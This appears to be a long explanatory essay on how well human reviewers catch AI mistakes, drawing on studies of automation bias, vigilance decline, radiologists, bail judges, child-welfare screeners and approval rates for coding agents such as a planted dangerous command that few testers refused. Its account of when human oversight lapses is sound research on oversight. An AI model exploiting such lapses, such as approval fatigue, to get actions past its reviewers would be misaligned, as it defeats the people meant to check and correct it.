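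A reviewer can also become too confident when they and the AI rely on the same evidence. Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a 50% chance that an applicant is hiding income, then sees a record that is four times as common among people who hide income as among people who don't. They should now be 80% sure. If the software flagged the applicant because of that same record, the flag adds no new evidence. But a caseworker who treats it as new multiplies the odds by four again and ends up 94% sure. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, shows that when people make this mistake, a more capable AI can make them less accurate, because they double-count more.

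People can also rely on AI too little. In a dataset of people answering questions with AI help, Bennouna found that they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, though the help still raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. Reviewers veto too many correct proposals when they distrust a good system, and approve too many wrong ones when they double-count its evidence.

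### One approval after another

If one approval helps, an organisation may be tempted to require several. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared what happens when fallible people judge projects in a hierarchy, where a project needs everyone's approval, and in a polyarchy, where any one person can approve it and a project that one person rejects can go to another.

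Suppose two people review each project, each approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. In a hierarchy, where both must approve, 64% of the good projects and 9% of the bad ones pass. In a polyarchy, where either can approve, 96% of the good projects and 51% of the bad ones pass.

An approval requirement makes the AI and the reviewer a hierarchy, in which an action goes ahead only if both approve it. That suits actions like air strikes and benefit refusals, where a wrong action usually does far more harm than a right one does good. It suits granting a benefit much less well, because a tenant who qualifies then needs two approvals. If the tenant can instead ask a person to reconsider when the software refuses, the arrangement is a polyarchy, in which one approval is enough.

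Each extra layer of review also adds wrongful vetoes, delay and expense. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, weighed the errors that more evaluation prevents against the cost of evaluating, and worked out the best size for each kind of organisation. For the welfare office, the best number of reviewers is two. With 5% of refusals wrong, one engaged reviewer is worth 412. Adding a second who checks whatever the first approved, with the same catch rate, wrongful veto rate, delay and cost per case, raises the total to about 480. A third lowers it to about 417, because few errors remain to be caught and every letter has now waited three times.

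Even the second reviewer is worth having only if they can find errors the first one missed. If they read the same file and reach the same verdicts, they catch no additional errors and cost the office about 136. Approvals from two colleagues who have the same training and look at the same screen may be worth less than one approval and a phone call.

### Why a reviewer would bother to check

The catch rate also depends on how carefully the reviewer checks, and a better AI gives them less reason to check carefully. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about the options does better to accept a subordinate's proposal than to pick blindly, so the subordinate has real authority even though the boss keeps the right to decide. In the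 same way, the software effectively decides when a caseworker hasn't opened the file, even though the caseworker can still stop the letter.

In their model, the boss's gain from learning the facts is proportional to 1 − αe, where e is the chance that the subordinate finds something to propose and α is the share of the best option's value that the boss can expect from the proposal. If α and e are both 0.8, learning the facts is worth 36% of the best option's value. If both are 0.99, it is worth about 2%. So even a conscientious boss checks a reliable subordinate less. A caseworker has even less reason to check, because the family bears the loss from a wrong refusal.

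Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency also lead to rubber-stamping. Their examples are company directors and outside members of thesis juries, who usually have to accept what they are given if they get involved only once the documents arrive. A reviewer who first hears of a case when the AI makes its proposal, with a deadline running, is in the same position. Overload can also benefit a company, because subordinates work harder to find good projects when they expect the boss to leave them alone. Software has no obvious equivalent of that initiative, so overloading a reviewer of AI proposals is mostly a loss.

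The office could pay people for effort, but *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that, under certain payment schemes, keeping effort up gets rapidly more expensive as the AI becomes more accurate. The welfare figures show why. Suppose the office pays a bonus for every case that ends in the right decision, and ignore wrongful vetoes. When the AI is wrong 5% of the time, careful checking makes 3% more cases come out right, so the bonus has to be about 1.7 to make up for 0.05 of effort. When the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, checking adds only 0.3%, so the bonus has to be about 17. The office would pay that bonus on nearly all 1,000 cases, at a total cost of more than 16,000, to protect right refusals worth 995. Paying only for errors caught is far cheaper, but then someone has to establish which vetoes were correct.

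Better AI may also attract reviewers who leave the work to it. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models the referees of scientific papers, who can decline to review, review the paper themselves, or accept and have an AI do it. In the model, once the AI is good enough, some people who would have declined accept and use the AI instead. The journal gets more referees, but they put in less effort on average.

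An opinion can supply some of the missing motive. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models a decision-maker who relies on an adviser to look for evidence. Both want the same result but start with different beliefs about the facts. The adviser chooses how hard to look and can hide evidence but can't fake it.

An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker looks harder for evidence, partly because they expect it to prove them right and bring the decision closer to their view. They also know that if they return with nothing, the decision-maker will suspect them of hiding something that went against them. The gain behind the first motive is easy to calculate if everyone sees what the adviser finds. Suppose the adviser's uncertainty about the facts has a variance of 1, and the evidence would halve it. A like-minded adviser gains 0.5 from finding the evidence. An adviser whose best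 guess starts 1 away from the decision-maker's gains 1.25, because the evidence also halves the disagreement. The model measures the loss from a disagreement as its square, so that loss falls from 1 to 0.25.

The drawback is that an adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker reveals less of what they find. If both advisers worked equally hard, the decision-maker should choose the like-minded one, who hides nothing. But Che and Kartik prove that when advisers choose how hard to work, one with at least a slight difference of opinion is better than one with none. A small disagreement gives the adviser almost no reason to hide evidence, and the extra effort it prompts more than makes up for what they do hide.

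A caseworker who believes the software mistakes gifts for income has a reason to phone applicants, but also a reason to leave an undeclared job out of the file if a call reveals one. In the formula, this belief raises the catch rate and may also raise the wrongful veto rate.

Different beliefs give a reviewer more reason to investigate than different values do. A caseworker who only wants the office to be more generous has no particular reason to expect a phone call to turn up evidence for a grant. A caseworker who wants generosity and also believes the software is wrong has more incentive to investigate than one who only believes the software is wrong.

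Che and Kartik's result depends on the adviser having to persuade somebody. An adviser who makes the decision loses both motives, and a reviewer with an unconditional veto is close to that position, since they can stop a letter on a hunch. Requiring evidence for a veto might therefore make reviewers work harder. But it would also make approving easier than vetoing, unless approvals need reasons too. And the reviewer could no longer serve as a check on abuse of power, because a soldier who must convince the general before refusing an order can't really refuse.

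An office can also unintentionally reward its reviewers for having no opinion of their own. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm evaluates them subjectively. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains that the boss wants a careful estimate from the worker but has only their own rough estimate to judge it by, so they reward the worker for coming close to that rough estimate. The worker then benefits from finding out what the boss thinks instead of what is true.

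With software, the worker doesn't even have to guess, because the proposal is on the screen. Suppose the office grades reviewers by how often they agree with the software. In the first example, the rubber-stamper agrees in 99.3% of cases and the engaged reviewer in 92.3%. The office would then give a bonus to the rubber-stamper, who leaves it 12 worse off, and a warning to the engaged reviewer, who leaves it 412 better off.

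Overcoming Bias objects that the theory doesn't quite fit real bosses. A boss who wanted honest estimates would hide their own until the last moment, yet bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions known. One explanation it offers is that superiors judge these bosses by whether their staff agree with them. The manager who bought the welfare software may feel a similar pressure, since every veto makes the purchase look a little worse.

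In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied to Prendergast that an optimally designed contract can get both effort and honesty from a worker, though few welfare offices can write such a contract. The problem is also much milder where appeals or audits later show which refusals were wrong, because the office can then reward reviewers for being right instead of for agreeing.

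### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the AI's error rate as fixed, but the prospect of review can change it. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as tax evasion and embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better. If the supplier tests its software more carefully because caseworkers will see the results, and wrong refusals fall from 50 to 40, harm to applicants falls by 200 without any vetoes. A minister who expects caseworkers to resist an order to cut off opposition districts may never give it. The records would then show no bad orders and no vetoes, and the formula would count the drawbacks of review but no benefit. Review can also raise the error rate if the supplier tests less because it counts on the caseworkers to find the faults.

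The formula also leaves out respect for the applicant, but one can work out how much that would have to be worth to justify the rule. With the more accurate AI, the engaged reviewer costs the office 134 per 1,000 applicants, or about 0.13 each, so the rule is worth keeping if having a person consider the case is worth more than that to the average applicant. Someone who thinks a machine must never make such decisions will reject this calculation, because they would keep the rule whatever it cost.

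L can include rare disasters, but they are easy to leave out. Suppose a drone unit has the same figures as the office with the more accurate AI. It proposes 1,000 strikes a month, of which five are wrong, and a wrong strike usually causes a loss of 20. But one in every 1,000 wrong strikes hits a target such as a neutral country's embassy and causes a loss of 100,000. L is then about 120 instead of 20, and the engaged reviewer is worth +166 instead of −134, provided they catch disasters as often as ordinary errors. Over five years the unit would see 300 wrong proposals, with a 74% chance that none of them was a disaster. An analyst who estimated L from those records would probably put it at 20 and recommend dropping the reviewer.

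Some losses are so large that expected value is a poor guide, even when it is calculated correctly. No number of good decisions afterwards can make up for a mistaken nuclear launch. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss other criteria. For decisions like this, a planner might set a maximum acceptable chance of disaster and accept whatever delay is needed to stay below it.

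## Do reviewers notice when the AI is wrong?

In the welfare example, a caseworker who caught 60% of the wrong refusals was very valuable, while one who caught 5% cost more than they saved. Researchers have measured catch rates near both figures. People sorting pictures of birds corrected at least 63% of an AI's mistakes, while programmers who had already answered 50 or more approval requests stopped about 5% of the dangerous commands they saw. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the reviewer knows the subject better than the AI, and on how many correct proposals they have reviewed before the wrong one.

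### Automation bias

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias with students flying a simulated aircraft. The instruments never failed, and the students knew that. Some students also had a computer aid that pointed out events they had to respond to. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

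Professional training helps, but less than one might hope. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard risk categories, and showed them a category that an AI had supposedly suggested for each. The researchers had invented the suggestions and deliberately made 12 of them wrong. On those 12, the least experienced radiologists chose the right category only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. When the suggestion was right, both groups scored about 80%. Because the AI was fictional, the result won't go out of date as a test of a real 2023 system would. But the suggestions were wrong for about a quarter of the mammograms, a much higher error rate than a hospital would accept in an AI it bought.

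In a 2024 study of automation bias in security decisions, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. Each person then saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly against its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. How much people relied on the advice also depended on how difficult the picture was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

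The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the study is weak evidence of how often a trained officer would be fooled. Still, the pattern is a warning for armies that plan to give their operators only a short introduction to AI.

### Boredom and lost practice

Even an unbiased reviewer can miss more as time goes on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed submarines. In 1948 he had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and press a key when it made an occasional jump of twice the usual distance. They missed about one in six jumps in the first half hour and about one in four after that.

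Reviewers miss more errors when they have other work to do. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when it kept switching between high and low. When they had nothing to do but watch the engines, they caught nearly all of the failures. A caseworker who has to answer the phone while checking consistently reliable software is in the same position as the people who caught about a third.

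Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, described the larger problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave the operators the tasks the designers couldn't automate, including taking over when the automation fails. An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand gets worse at it, and then has to do it when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also anticipated Ben Green's objection to asking staff to check a computer that was chosen because it judges better than they do.

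The best-known evidence that AI erodes a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

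Lost skill may not explain the whole drop. Nobody assigned patients to the AI at random, and the clinics did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period. Even with the AI on, the doctors found growths in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials generally find that such AI raises detection, so something else had probably changed too, such as the workload or the mix of patients.

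The evidence on language models is more recent and thinner. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", because the more people use AI, the less they practise the judgment needed to oversee it. They cite studies linking regular use to weaker critical thinking, and an early experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain connectivity. This evidence does not show that reviewers catch fewer errors. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is important for approval because a reviewer who can no longer do the job unaided has no independent view to apply.

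### Why a better AI's mistakes are harder to catch

An AI's mistakes become rarer as it gets more accurate, and people are bad at finding rare things. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as an airport screener looks for knives in baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people gave up on an image sooner, often in less time than they normally needed to spot a tool.

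Some of these misses happened because people responded too hastily. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared in a similar task if people could take back an answer. Wolfe's group then showed that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct their answers. The effect also occurs in experts. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added a set of mammograms to several months of ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. When radiologists read the set in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

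Fewer errors can get through in total even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. With Wolfe's figures, searchers who look at 1,000 images miss 35 tools if half the images contain one, but only three if one in a hundred does. As targets become rarer, searching becomes less useful and at some point falls below the break-even point, but travellers are still safer when fewer bags contain knives.

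A reviewer may also check a reliable AI less often on purpose, as the boss does in Aghion and Tirole's model. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this choice for a recruiter who uses an AI to pick out good candidates. The AI scores each candidate, and the recruiter uses the score to work out the chance that the candidate is good. A proper check takes effort but always reveals the truth, so the recruiter checks only when the chance of being wrong without one is high enough to justify the effort.

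The table applies the model to a case where half the candidates are good and a check costs a fifth of the value of a right decision.

| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter checks | AI errors per 1,000 | Errors left after review | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 354 | 14 | 96% |
| 75% | 60% | 250 | 40 | 84% |
| 88% | 26% | 125 | 37 | 70% |
| 97% | 6% | 31 | 12 | 61% |

As the AI becomes more accurate, the recruiter checks less and catches a smaller share of its mistakes. When the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, the final decisions get worse, because the recruiter's checking declines faster than the AI's errors do. Above 75%, the gains in accuracy outweigh the decline in checking, and fewer errors remain.

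These catch rates are optimistic, because the model's recruiter always finds the truth by checking and knows exactly how doubtful each case is. The errors the recruiter misses are those the AI made with confidence. Real software often doesn't show how doubtful a case is, and as developers fix its obvious mistakes, the remaining ones are more likely to be mistakes a person would make too, such as taking the gift in the bank record for income.

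Dell'Acqua then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job that required mathematical ability. He checked their judgments against the applicants' real scores on an international maths test. Some recruiters had no AI. The rest had an AI that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew which. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and were more likely to pick the candidate it recommended. Dell'Acqua reports that they also judged candidates less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI, an effect that came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

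The finding about accuracy is weaker than its popular retelling suggests. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% AI. The one-point gap between the two AI groups is tiny. The difference was clearer on a measure that accounted for recruiters' confidence, but it was only just statistically significant by the usual test. Collins doubts that it would replicate, but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

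Collins also notices something that the phrase "asleep at the wheel" hides. Had the recruiters with the 85% AI followed it every time, they would have been right 85% of the time. They rejected so much good advice that they ended up more than ten points lower. They put in less effort than the others and still interfered too much, which is about the worst combination a reviewer can offer. (The experiment predates today's AI, but it varied only how often the advice was right and how the researchers described it, so its age matters less than its size.)

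### Radiologists who trust the AI too little

Like Dell'Acqua's recruiters, the radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) discounted good advice. The study had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. It treated the average opinion of five senior specialists as the right answer. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, even though it had seen only the X-rays.

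Showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI rated a disease as very unlikely, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. They also became less accurate in cases where they would have confidently ruled out disease without the AI.

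Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two habits. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the two readings as independent evidence although both came from the same X-ray, a version of the double-counting that can make a caseworker too sure of a flag. The double-counting made the AI's help harmful, since giving the AI too little weight would only have reduced the benefit. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI advice, also found automation neglect.

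The radiologists did have useful information that the AI lacked. Seeing the clinical history made their estimates about 4% more accurate. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own would have scored 0.88. The AI was a 2019 design. A newer one would presumably beat more of the radiologists, but it wouldn't stop them from counting the same shadow on the lung twice, once in their own reading and once in the AI's prediction.

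The patients' treatment was long over in the experiment, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed radiologists at work. It used records of 117,063 scans and covered 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced AI between 2019 and 2022 to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed 2 to 3% of the time throughout.

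The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that the radiologists had learned when the AI was right, or that they had begun deferring to it. The agreement figures are consistent with both explanations. Death rates among patients stayed about the same, which is mildly reassuring, but a few missed clots might not noticeably change the death rate. The 2 to 3% figure is harder to interpret and probably more important. A missed clot is the deadlier mistake, and the AI shows no orange alert for a clot it fails to detect.

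Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others rejected almost none. The researchers also tracked how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an alert to view it. Those who viewed about a quarter of alerts agreed with the AI's flagged clots 91% of the time. Agreement was 81% both for those who viewed 8%, who seem to have been bypassing the alerts, and for those who viewed 45%, who seem to have been vetting them.

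### When a person improves on the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

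The average covers two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at the task, the two together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

In one set of experiments, adding people raised the AI's accuracy on one task and lowered it on another, though the design and the AI's own accuracy were the same. The AI sorted bird pictures correctly 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Out of 100 pictures, the AI got 27 wrong and the pair only 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes, or 63%. The AI also judged whether hotel reviews were fake with 73% accuracy, but people alone were right only 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and the two together scored 69%. People must have changed more answers from right to wrong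 than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI.

Even reviewers who are better than the AI at a task can miss its mistakes. Ethan Mollick describes in Big Think an experiment in which researchers gave management consultants a problem with misleading data, chosen because the AI would get it wrong. Without AI, 84% of the consultants solved it. With AI, only 60 to 70% did. The experiment used an AI model from 2023, and a current one might well solve the problem, but the result still shows that people can fail to catch an error in work they could have done correctly themselves.

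Most of the early experiments tested simple prediction programs. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and extract data. By late October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The pattern has therefore persisted with much more capable AI.

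The second result comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, since few researchers tested the AI alone. The extracted data may also contain errors, because people audited only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models in it were probably out of date when the papers appeared. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more tasks will resemble the hotel review task rather than the bird task.

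Still, these averages don't show that a reviewer usually does harm. They count every mistake equally, so a reviewer who spoils two good decisions to stop one disaster lowers the score but may be well worth having. Also, in most of the experiments people chose an answer with the AI's help, which is a somewhat different job from vetoing a proposal.

Laboratory experiments can understate or overstate how well reviewers catch AI errors. Many participants are online workers earning small sums for work they have never done before, and Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that such workers gained less from AI than other people did. They can't phone the applicant or ask a colleague, and nobody loses a home if they get it wrong. These conditions make reviewers look worse than they might be at work. On the other hand, the AI in the bird experiment was wrong 27% of the time. A reviewer who sees an error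 in about one case in four stays alert, but would probably catch a smaller share of errors if only one case in 200 was wrong.

Some combinations of people and AI clearly work. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models, covering over 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of doctors or of AI models alone, because people and AI made different mistakes that tended to cancel out. Adding a single AI to a group of people helped, and so did adding a person to a group of AIs. Pooling keeps these opinions independent, while approval tends not to, since a doctor who has already seen the AI's diagnosis is likely to drift towards it. The study is therefore good evidence that people still know things the AI doesn't, but weaker evidence that they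 would use that knowledge when asked to approve a finished proposal.

### Approving an agent step by step

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and changing files, have made millions of people reviewers of this kind. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, was designed to ask for permission before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

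Most of these commands are routine and deserve approval, so measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires planting some. Anthropic did this through a research company, which hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

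Anthropic published this result to justify no longer asking for each approval by default, so it had a reason to want human review to look bad. The testers were also working in a mock-up, and people whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated. Working programmers could catch dangerous commands at two or three times the measured rate and still approve most of them. The fall in that rate over the session is harder to explain away, and Mackworth and Wolfe would have predicted it for a single bad command among dozens of harmless ones.

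The same users are much less compliant when Claude presents a plan for the whole task, rejecting it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections presumably reflect taste rather than caught errors, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. But programmers usually have an opinion about how to build the program, and seldom have one about one more file command in a long series. Reviewers seem to engage when they are asked about something they already have a view on.

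An agent can carry out a good plan badly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also point out that an agent's user has two conflicting jobs, checking the agent's actions and getting the task finished, and each refusal delays the task. The caseworker, by contrast, gains nothing personally when a letter goes out. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, adds that agents act quickly and across many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread before anyone sees it.

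Checking everything can also be unpleasant. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found it ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is understandable but a poor way to find the AI's mistakes. Only four small groups took part, so the workshops show how the work can feel, not how well people in general do it.

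Experienced users of Claude Code rely less on step-by-step approval than new users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% after 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts to when it stops) in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. In the terms used for weapons, these users shift from being in the loop, where they approve each action, towards being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and can intervene.

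Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are watching actively and know better when to step in, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says experienced users don't intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting fit both readings. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough to carry on alone. If those shares hold for experienced users, they correct the agent or supply missing context in roughly 3% of turns.

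We can't tell whether 3% is a lot without knowing how often the agent goes wrong, which the figures don't measure. Stepping in late is often good enough in programming, because users can undo most mistakes. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of almost a million actions, sampled from the many products that other companies build on its models, were irreversible. Noticing a mistake ten minutes late matters more when the agent has sent a customer a bad email, because the user can apologise but can't take the email back the way a programmer can restore an old file.

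## When reviewers disagree with the AI, who is right?

Reviewers who have stopped paying attention rarely disagree with the AI, but a reviewer who does disagree can still be wrong. A caseworker might block the AI's refusal because the undeclared income turned out to be a gift, or because the applicant reminds them of a cousin. The office would record both decisions the same way, as vetoes.

How often a reviewer needs to be right depends on the stakes. In the welfare office, a veto was worthwhile even if the refusal had only a 5% chance of being wrong. If a wrong refusal and a wrong veto were equally bad, the reviewer would have to be right more than half the time. Researchers have mostly studied decisions in between, such as whether to investigate a family, hire an applicant or jail a defendant before trial. In these studies, some reviewers did better than the software alone and others did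 worse.

### Call screeners and a faulty score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call screener decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016, the screener has seen a score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from county records such as earlier reports and criminal history. If the software rates the risk that a child will have to leave home above a set level, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

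For a time, a fault made the software read some entries in those records as zero. Most of the scores it showed were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used 11,802 reports to see whether screeners had noticed. The fault gave them a rare opportunity, because planting wrong scores in real reports of abuse would have been unethical.

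Screeners often picked out families who needed help even though the AI had scored them too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the cases where the score was too low and around 30% of the others. Of the families they visited, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the rest.

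The screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the cases that the software had wrongly marked as high-risk, which can be read as their catch rate. But they also declined 34% of all the marked cases, so their wrongful veto rate can't have been far below 34%. Some of those vetoes may have been reasonable, since a screener also considers what the caller said. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found the opposite pattern among Maryland judges, who tended to discount recommended sentences that human error had made too long but went along with mistakenly short ones for violent offences. Reviewers may mainly catch the errors they already worry about.

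The screeners did use the score. After the software was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases it rated as highest-risk, up from 58% of similar cases before, while the total share they investigated stayed at about 45%. This matters because screeners who ignored the score would also have seemed to catch its errors.

The screeners had heard the call and could look up the county records themselves. They had also learned the job before the software existed. Nobody knows whether screeners who started later would do as well, and if Bainbridge is right about lost practice, they might not.

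In a 2022 study, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions in the same county. Relying on the software alone would have led to investigations of Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, but with screeners deciding, the gap was 9 points. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that the screeners reduce the software's bias. By contrast, in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, seeing a score led workers to narrow the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children.

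A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better. Screeners who chose families by lottery would have had no racial gap but would have protected very few children. The faulty scores are stronger evidence for human review, because social workers later visited the families.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In 2018, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li published the best-known evidence against overrides. They studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs and had introduced a test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Workers hired afterwards stayed in their jobs about 15% longer. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who did this more often hired workers who left sooner.

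A manager who has met an applicant may know something that the test missed. If that were the usual reason for overruling the test, the managers who overruled it most should have made better hires. Managers also sometimes passed over a green applicant and hired them later, so the researchers could check some of the rejected options. Those applicants stayed longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them.

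### The outcome that nobody sees

Researchers seldom see how the rejected option would have turned out. If an operator vetoes a strike on a truck and it drives away, nobody may ever learn whether it was a rocket launcher. If a judge jails a defendant whom the software would have released, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime. Without those outcomes, researchers can't calculate a catch rate or a wrongful veto rate.

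*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Software there uses facts such as a defendant's age and past arrests to predict whether they will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or jail. The judges rejected 54% of its recommendations to jail and 12% of its recommendations to release.

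The court records alone are consistent with any share of the judges, from none to 98%, having done worse than the software. The share would be 98% if every defendant the judges jailed would have behaved perfectly on release, and zero if every one of them would have got into trouble.

To narrow it down, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, and their results are close to what would happen if the court jailed nobody. For each judge, the researchers plotted the share of released defendants who got into trouble against the share of all defendants released. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

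The line implied that 14.7% of all defendants would miss court or be arrested again if the court released everyone. Among the 83% who were released, the rate was 15.9%. For both figures to be true, only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if released, which means the judges were jailing people who were safer on average than the people they released. The 9% is rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would move it by about six points.

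To avoid penalizing judges simply for being strict, the researchers compared each judge with what the software would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. About 90% of the judges did worse than the software, and about 10% did better. Around 69% of all the judges, with a wide margin of error, did worse than they would have by choosing at random. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points.

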